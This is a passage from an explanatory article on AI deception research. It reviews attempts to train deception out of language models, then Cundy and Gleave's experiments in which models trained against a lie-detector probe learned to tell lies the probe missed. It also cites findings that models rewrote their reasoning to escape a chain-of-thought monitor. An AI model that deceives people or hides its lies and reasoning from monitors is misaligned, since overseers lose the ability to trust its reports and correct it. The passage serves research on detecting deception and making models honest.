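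These tests resemble the training prompts in that the honest answer always names the place the model would choose for itself, so a model could pass by giving Bob the advice it would follow. Learning to do that wouldn't obviously stop an agent from claiming to have finished a task it had failed. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also mixed. In Gemma, deception fell by 91 points, but the first measure of overlap that Carauleanu and colleagues used across the model did not change. They found greater overlap only when they looked at a different set of layers.

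These experiments give little support to the strong claim in *AI Deception* that developers can't remove deception without damaging a model's core intelligence. General test scores stayed the same for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the larger models, while e-PoG's agents got better at completing tasks within the rules. But the experiments removed only particular kinds of deception from fairly small models.

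### Using a lie detector in training

The most disputed proposal is to train a model using a lie detector. The detector might catch lies that human raters miss, so that training rewards honesty more. But the model could also learn to tell lies that the detector misses, which would leave developers with a deceptive model and a useless detector. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised suspicious chains of thought, models changed their reasoning to avoid detection by the monitor.

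In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this kind of training makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information the model had received. For example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant about recent problems, and the assistant either reports a failure recorded in its log or denies it.

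Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples, which had correct labels, then used it to check the deceptive answers in the rest. They simulated raters with a formula that scored a truthful answer at 1, a missed lie at 2 and a caught lie at −1. They then trained the model on the resulting preferences. The table shows three of the outcomes.

| How the model trained | Lies the probe caught | Deceptive answers afterwards |
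|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning on its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

In the second row, the model gained from lying because it learned to tell the kinds of lie that the probe missed, and almost all its answers scored below the probe's threshold. Indiscriminate lying would have earned less than the truth. If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, an average lie earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*, which is more than the 1 earned by the truth only if *t* is below one-third. At 57%, an average lie would earn about 0.3.

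Three conditions favoured honesty:

- The probe caught most lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%.
- The model had little chance to experiment. A model that learns from fixed pairs of answers doesn't try out its own lies and see which ones succeed.
- A penalty kept the model close to an honest earlier version. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty brought deception down towards zero.

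Some of the evasive models were still detectable. Many of their lies scored higher than honest answers, though below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold would catch more of these lies but also cause more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one it was trained with.

These results come from models with up to eight billion parameters, tested on new questions from the same dataset. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with people 91% of the time. More capable models might learn to evade a detector from fewer missed lies, and developers of reasoning models increasingly use weaker penalties on how far training moves a model from its earlier version. A detection rate above 90% is also hard to reach outside such a dataset. The "Did you lie?" probe would fall far short of that rate on the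 lies that Cooney and colleagues trained into their models, unless it also flagged many honest answers.

Researchers disagree about whether everyone who proposes a lie detector should have to test how it holds up when a model trains against it. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 25 researchers who voted on principles for evaluating detectors. Only two of 16 voters thought a paper must include this test, and nine wanted to drop the principle altogether. Several argued that this is a separate research question. One proposed compromise was for authors to at least state whether they claim their detector is safe to train against.
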